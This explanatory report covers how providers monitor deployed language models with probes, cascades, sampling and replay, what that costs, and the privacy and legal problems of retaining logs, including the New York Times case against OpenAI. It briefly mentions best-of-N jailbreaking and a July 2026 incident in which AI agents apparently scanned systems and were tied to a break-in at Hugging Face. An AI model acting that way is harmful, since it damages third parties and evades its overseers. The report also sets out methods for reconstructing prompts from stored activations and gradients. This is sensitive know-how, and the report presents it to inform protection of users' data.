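Sampling suits systematic faults because one confirmed example can lead engineers to the cause, and fixing the cause helps every affected customer. It suits misuse less well because each case is a separate event. If one exchange in 100,000 is an attack, a million exchanges contain about ten. Inspecting a random 300,000 of them would catch about three attacks and miss the other seven. To catch 95% of attacks this way, a company has to inspect 95% of its traffic, which is why the systems for Gemini and Claude run a lightweight probe on every exchange.

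A test can also miss faulty replies that are in the sample. Suppose the travel company replays 300 random requests, and 1% of all requests go to a server with the wrong weights. The sample will contain about three bad replies. If the company averages all 300 scores, those three will change the average too little to notice. If it tests each reply separately with a false positive rate of 1%, it will also get about three false alarms, which it can't easily tell apart from the real faults.

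A better plan is to sample by server. If the company has 100 servers and replays three requests from each, still 300 in total, all three from the faulty server will look suspicious, while the false alarms will be scattered over the others. This works only if the log identifies the server behind each reply, and detecting a small change would require more requests per server.

Text is cheap enough to store that the company needn't discard any to save money, although privacy may be a reason to. It could store activations from a random 0.1% of exchanges for about $24 a month, plus those from every exchange that a monitor flags. It could then use the random sample to check whether ordinary probe scores are shifting, while the flagged exchanges would include most of the known attacks.

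A company can also limit its spending by fixing the share of traffic that a second model reviews. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* tested a cascade in which the second model reviewed the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median. This suited the test sets, where half the examples were high-stakes and the doubtful cases therefore scored near the median. In live traffic where attacks are rare, the median case is a harmless request, so the company should send the second model the requests with the highest scores.

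### The options compared

The table shows the cost of each option for a million exchanges a month, each with 600 tokens of input and 400 of output. The company runs the 80-layer model on its own GPUs and keeps the records for one month. Serving this traffic takes about 214 GPU-hours, or $640, if the model reads text four times as fast as it generates it, which is the middle of the range given earlier for replay.

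| Option | Storage | Extra computing | Basis of the computing figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata, 1 KB per exchange | $0.02 | Very little | Assumption |
| Full text | $0.07 | Very little | Assumption |
| Linear probes on all traffic | $0.04 | $13 | 2% slowdown, measured with 1,000 probes on one layer of a smaller model |
| Cascade | $0.04 | $29 | As above, plus arithmetic for a model of the same size that reads 5.5% of exchanges |
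| Replay of 300 exchanges a day | Under $0.01 | $3 | Arithmetic |
| Reference set of 200 prompts, ten times each, every week | Under $0.01 | $6 | Arithmetic |
| Raw activations from all layers | $24,400 | $6–21 | 1.0–3.3% slowdown, measured on smaller models |

Only the slowdown percentages are measurements. The storage column is calculated from published prices, and all the computing costs in dollars depend on the assumed speed and price of a GPU. The 5.5% is the share that Anthropic's probe forwarded in its trial on live traffic, and another company's share could be quite different.

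Some costs don't appear in the table. Replay costs $3 if the company can rent GPUs for an hour or so a month, but the trusted copy needs at least two 80 GB GPUs to hold its weights, and keeping them on all the time would cost about $4,400 a month. At the alarm rate of 0.05% and the five minutes per alarm used earlier, human review takes 42 hours a month. At an assumed $50 an hour, this costs about $2,100, over 70 times the computing cost of the cascade. Gao did not measure the costs of human review or of wrongly blocked actions, and therefore does not claim that the monitors would be worth deploying overall.

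### Who can afford to monitor

A large developer pays for the engineering once and spreads the cost over a very large number of requests. It already controls the serving software, has staff who can modify it, and can use the same probe design for several products. A 2% slowdown is a bigger concern for it than the cost of building the probe, because the slowdown affects every GPU in the fleet.

For a business that runs open weights, by contrast, engineering time costs more than computing. If one month of an engineer's time costs $10,000, the same money would pay for the cascade's computing for almost 29 years at a million exchanges a month. Ready-made software therefore matters more than cheaper computing. DMI-Lib is open source and works with vLLM and Hugging Face's software, but somebody still has to install it, choose the capture points, and collect labelled examples for a probe. Until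 that work is done, the business can keep metadata and text, run a reference set, and replay a few hundred requests a day.

An API customer can't put a probe on the provider's model, so to screen its traffic it has to run or rent a separate classifier that reads all the text again. If the classifier were as large as the model in the example, this would cost about $290 a month instead of $13. A smaller classifier would cost less.

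Checking whether the provider has changed the model is much cheaper. Even a small firm can afford the border-input method of Chauvin and colleagues, which costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-best text-only method. Finding suitable prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the services they tested.

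## Privacy of the recorded data

Storing the text of every conversation costs a company very little, so the main reason to delete it is privacy. The booking assistant's log contains names, travel dates and sometimes card numbers. General chatbots also receive medical questions, legal drafts and source code, often with details about people who never used the service, such as a colleague named in a pasted email. An agent's log may include the contents of every file it opened.

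### Who can read a log, and for how long

Some of the developer's staff can usually read some conversations. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, as it stood in July 2026, nobody at the company can read retained business conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that automated systems have flagged, and a log they can't alter records each access. Developers may also hire contractors to review or label conversations. In a business account, the customer's administrators may also read them. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default retention period of six years for transcripts of coding sessions on employees' machines.

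Logs can be exposed without a break-in. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It held more than a million log lines, including chat histories and secret keys.

The table lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's data retention terms. The periods for Claude's consumer plans and ordinary API come from BAA Atlas' *Does Claude train on your data?*, an unofficial guide, and the rest come from the companies' own pages.

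| Service | How long the company normally keeps text | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Legal or security reasons |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; some features store data until the customer deletes it |
| OpenAI API with zero data retention | Not after the request | Images flagged as possible child abuse; features that need storage; severe risks |
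| Claude, consumer plans | 30 days, or up to five years if the user allows training | Legal or safety reasons |
| Claude API | 7 days | Flagged text up to two years, safety scores up to seven |
| Claude API with zero data retention | Not after the reply | Legal duties and misuse; Anthropic keeps the safety classifier's results |

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract with exceptions, and customers need approval to get it. After written notice, OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read that content.

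On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, even for zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers. It argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that many customers in regulated industries objected and that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models.

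OpenAI and Anthropic then proposed to give customers control of the logs. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing. Customers keep the text on their own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under their own encryption keys, and software automatically searches for patterns across requests. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar design for later in the autumn, and allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until then.

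In Anthropic's design, alerts go directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate them. This works well against an outsider with a stolen key, but badly if the customer is misusing the model, unless Anthropic also receives its own signal. Neither system is for consumer plans, whose users send some of the most personal text.

### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

A court can override any of these schedules. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other publishers later joined. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their work. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise delete, because she thought deleting them could destroy evidence, according to The Decoder.

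According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order required the company to keep ordinary API traffic and the chats of Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, including deleted chats. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans. Zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers were also unaffected, because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve.

OpenAI (2025) objected to the preservation order before District Judge Sidney Stein in June. According to Dataconomy, Stein rejected its arguments that the order was a heavy engineering burden and conflicted with European data-protection law, noting that OpenAI's terms allow it to keep data for legal reasons. Wang approved a later agreement between the two sides on 9 October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the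 Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had identified.

The parties also disagreed over which logs the publishers could see. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI's own account, puts the original demand at 1.4 billion conversations. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) begins with a request for 120 million. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million instead, and the publishers accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected the proposal, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

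The court found that unrelated conversations were relevant too, since they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with news articles. Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but thought the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order protected them enough. He distinguished chats from wiretapped phone calls because users had submitted their messages to OpenAI voluntarily.

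The 20 million conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). That period ended six months before the preservation order, so most were presumably chats that users had never deleted. Ordinary retention made these conversations available to the publishers' lawyers, although the order caused more public alarm.

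Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. On 9 July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it could search its logs and training data for their work (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026) and opposed the motion in court on 14 August. By 2 November Stein had not ruled on the main question, whether training on the articles was fair use, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. According to The Standard's *NYT alleges Microsoft,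 OpenAI knew using news content was theft*, no ruling is expected before 2027.

### Are activations and gradients only numbers?

Deleting the text and keeping only activations or gradients avoids these privacy problems only if nobody, inside or outside the company, can turn those numbers back into text.

Data stored as numbers can still be readable. A tokenised prompt, for example, is a list of numbers, and anyone with the public vocabulary file can convert it back to text.

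Turning activations back into text takes more work. But because each activation depends only on the weights and the tokens so far, someone with the weights and one stored vector per token can recover a prompt as follows:

1. Try every token in the vocabulary in first position, and keep the one whose activation matches the stored vector.
2. With that token fixed, try every token in second position.
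3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

This takes at most 128 million trials for a 1,000-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. For a model with 70 billion weights, the trials would take about 12 GPU-hours, or $37, at the GPU speed and price assumed in the section on costs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different activations, and describes a method of this kind that recovered the test prompts exactly.

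Compressing the recorded activations may not protect privacy much. The activation fingerprints that Karvonen and colleagues proposed for checking weights use 40 to 160 bits per token, and 17 bits are enough to identify one token among 128,000. Someone with the weights and the projection matrix could in principle recover the text by searching for tokens that produce matching fingerprints, although numerical differences between machines would make the search less reliable.

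An outsider without the weights can sometimes recover the text too. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to guess the text behind an embedding, embed its guess, compare the two vectors and correct the guess. The method needed only query access to the embedding model. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, and full names from a set of clinical notes, but exact recovery was much rarer for longer passages. Companies that log embeddings to detect drift may therefore be storing text that others can recover. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used a trained model to recover 27% of hidden prompts exactly from Llama 2's probabilities for a single next token.

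Gradients can contain their training data almost literally. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for W is δxᵀ. Take x = (0.2, 0.6) and δ = (0.5, −1):

δxᵀ = [0.1, 0.3; −0.2, −0.6]

Both rows are multiples of x. If the layer has a bias term, the gradient for that term is δ, so dividing the first row by 0.5 gives x exactly.

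A batch of examples produces a sum of such terms, which can still reveal the inputs. If the batch has fewer tokens than the layer has dimensions, the rows of the sum are all combinations of the true inputs, and an attacker can test whether each token in the vocabulary fits such a combination. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) used this to recover the text of batches of up to 128 examples almost perfectly. The attacker needs the weights and the raw gradients, which the server in a federated system has unless it receives only encrypted sums. The summaries that operators tend to log, such as the length of a batch's gradient, would not be enough.

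Raw activations and gradients therefore need the same protection as text. OpenAI, for example, encrypts a prompt's attention vectors when it caches them on a GPU machine's local storage, and deletes them within 24 hours.

### A score is still a label

A single probe score for a whole exchange is two bytes, far too little to reconstruct a conversation. Storing a score for every token is less safe because two bytes can distinguish 65,536 values. Someone with the weights and the probe could rule out most candidate tokens at each position and use grammar to choose among the rest. Rounding the scores, or keeping only the highest one, removes most of this risk.

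A score can harm someone even if it reveals no text, because it labels their account as suspicious. Under terms published in 2025, Anthropic keeps the text of flagged chats for up to two years and the scores for up to seven. A label could therefore exist for five years without the conversation needed to check it. Fewer than 2% of alarms from a monitor with typical settings would be correct, according to the earlier calculation, so an unreviewed flag is poor evidence against a user.

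In the EU such a label is very likely personal data. The Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, because they expressed an opinion about the candidate's performance. People can ask to see their personal data and have errors corrected. It would be reasonable to delete unreviewed scores along with the text, and to store the reviewer's decision with each reviewed score.

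### Duties to keep records and duties to limit them

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate (Article 12). Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but not booking train tickets. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

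The Act specifies in detail what logs must contain for only one use, remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, Article 12 calls for logging "events" relevant to the article's purposes and doesn't expressly require the full text of prompts.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, including to the booking assistant. The company must limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and keep it no longer than that purpose requires. People can ask the company to erase their data under Article 17.

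Suppose the travel company also uses a model to rank job applicants, and after two months a rejected applicant asks it to erase her data. Once the AI Act's postponed logging duty applies in December 2027, the company can keep the required log, because Article 17 of the GDPR exempts data that EU or national law obliges it to hold. It can't cite that duty before then. The exemption would not automatically cover the full text of her application, but the company might keep the text on another ground, such as defending itself if she sues for discrimination.

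The Act also limits the conflict, because its six-month minimum applies unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. In 2021 France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, recommended keeping conventional logs of who accessed or changed personal data for six months to a year in most cases, which is compatible with the Act's minimum. Those logs contain much less than a conversation, so the recommendation is weak support for keeping full prompts that long.

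Foreign court orders are a harder case because the exemption for legal obligations covers only EU and member-state law. OpenAI therefore couldn't have relied on it to keep Europeans' deleted chats under an American court order. The agreement of October 2025 removed most of those chats from the dispute but didn't settle which law should prevail.

Whether the GDPR covers activations depends on who holds them. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes may be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each can reasonably identify the person. A developer with the weights and account numbers can usually do so, while an outside researcher with a few unlabelled vectors from a closed model may not be able to.

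### What the technical compromises give up

Redaction removes names and numbers, but the remaining text can still identify somebody. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each user's name. Reporters at The New York Times identified one of them, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. Redaction software also misses some names. If it removed 99% of names from 20 million conversations with one name each, 200,000 names would remain.

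Deleting logs quickly reduces the damage from a leak, but some problems take time to notice. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face 23 days after a security tool first detected their scanning. By then, a seven-day limit would have deleted the earliest logs, while a 30-day limit would have left OpenAI a week to save them.

A server can compute a probe's score in memory, then keep only the score and discard the text and activations. This avoids storing any content, but nobody can check afterwards whether an alarm was correct.

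Aggregate analysis keeps descriptions of groups of conversations. In Anthropic's system, *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, a model describes each group, and the system discards groups that are too small. On artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam, which no single conversation would have revealed.

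Small groups can still give people away, so some analysts want a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results, a method M must satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If each person adds at most one to a count, random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε is enough. With ε = 0.1, that is about 14. The noise hardly affects a count of 5,000 flagged exchanges, but it makes a count of ten attacks too unreliable to use. If one person can add up to 20, the noise has to be 20 times as large.

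Confidential computing runs the analysis inside a TEE, the protected hardware area described earlier, so the developer's staff can't read the text. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that using a TEE slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%. The organisational problems are harder. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among them. For instance, each new version of the detector has a new hash that somebody has to approve.

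Each method rules out some investigations:

| Method | An investigation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Redaction | Linking two fraud attempts through the name or card they share |
| Deletion after 30 days | Comparing today's answers with those from before a fault that stayed hidden for months |
| Scoring in memory | Finding out why an account was flagged, or running a new probe on last month's traffic |
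| Aggregate analysis | Explaining one customer's wrong ticket, or finding a lone attacker |
| Differential privacy | Any question about one person |
| Confidential computing | Any question that the approved software can't answer |

### The dispute over keeping content

Those who want to keep content argue that serious misuse can't be investigated without it. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report that its 30-day rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", but considered it essential for detecting coordinated attacks. The July 2026 incident supports the case for keeping content, since METR could not have learned from token counts alone what the agents were planning. Keeping content can also help clear users who are wrongly flagged,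 for example by letting a reviewer see that a chemistry question was homework.

Those who regard routine content logging as surveillance object that most of the people logged have done nothing harmful. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, keeping logs for 30 days means storing 300 million exchanges to capture 3,000 harmful ones. People who expect a stranger to read their questions may stop asking about an illness or a violent partner. Promises about how a log will be used can also fail, because once it exists it is available for other purposes. Probably few people who used ChatGPT in 2023 expected newspapers' lawyers to receive their chats, even with the names removed.

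The case for reading flagged content is strong, and even ZDR contracts make exceptions for the most serious cases. The case for storing everyone's text in advance depends on how much serious misuse can be detected only by looking across many requests, and over what period. If the customer controls the storage, fewer people can read the text, but it still exists, and a court could order the customer to produce it. Anthropic's announcement cites "substantial evidence of attempted misuse", including stolen credentials, but gives no count of the cases the company caught only because it had kept 30 days of text. Comparing that count with the number of harmless conversations its staff opened would do more to settle the dispute than either side's general arguments.
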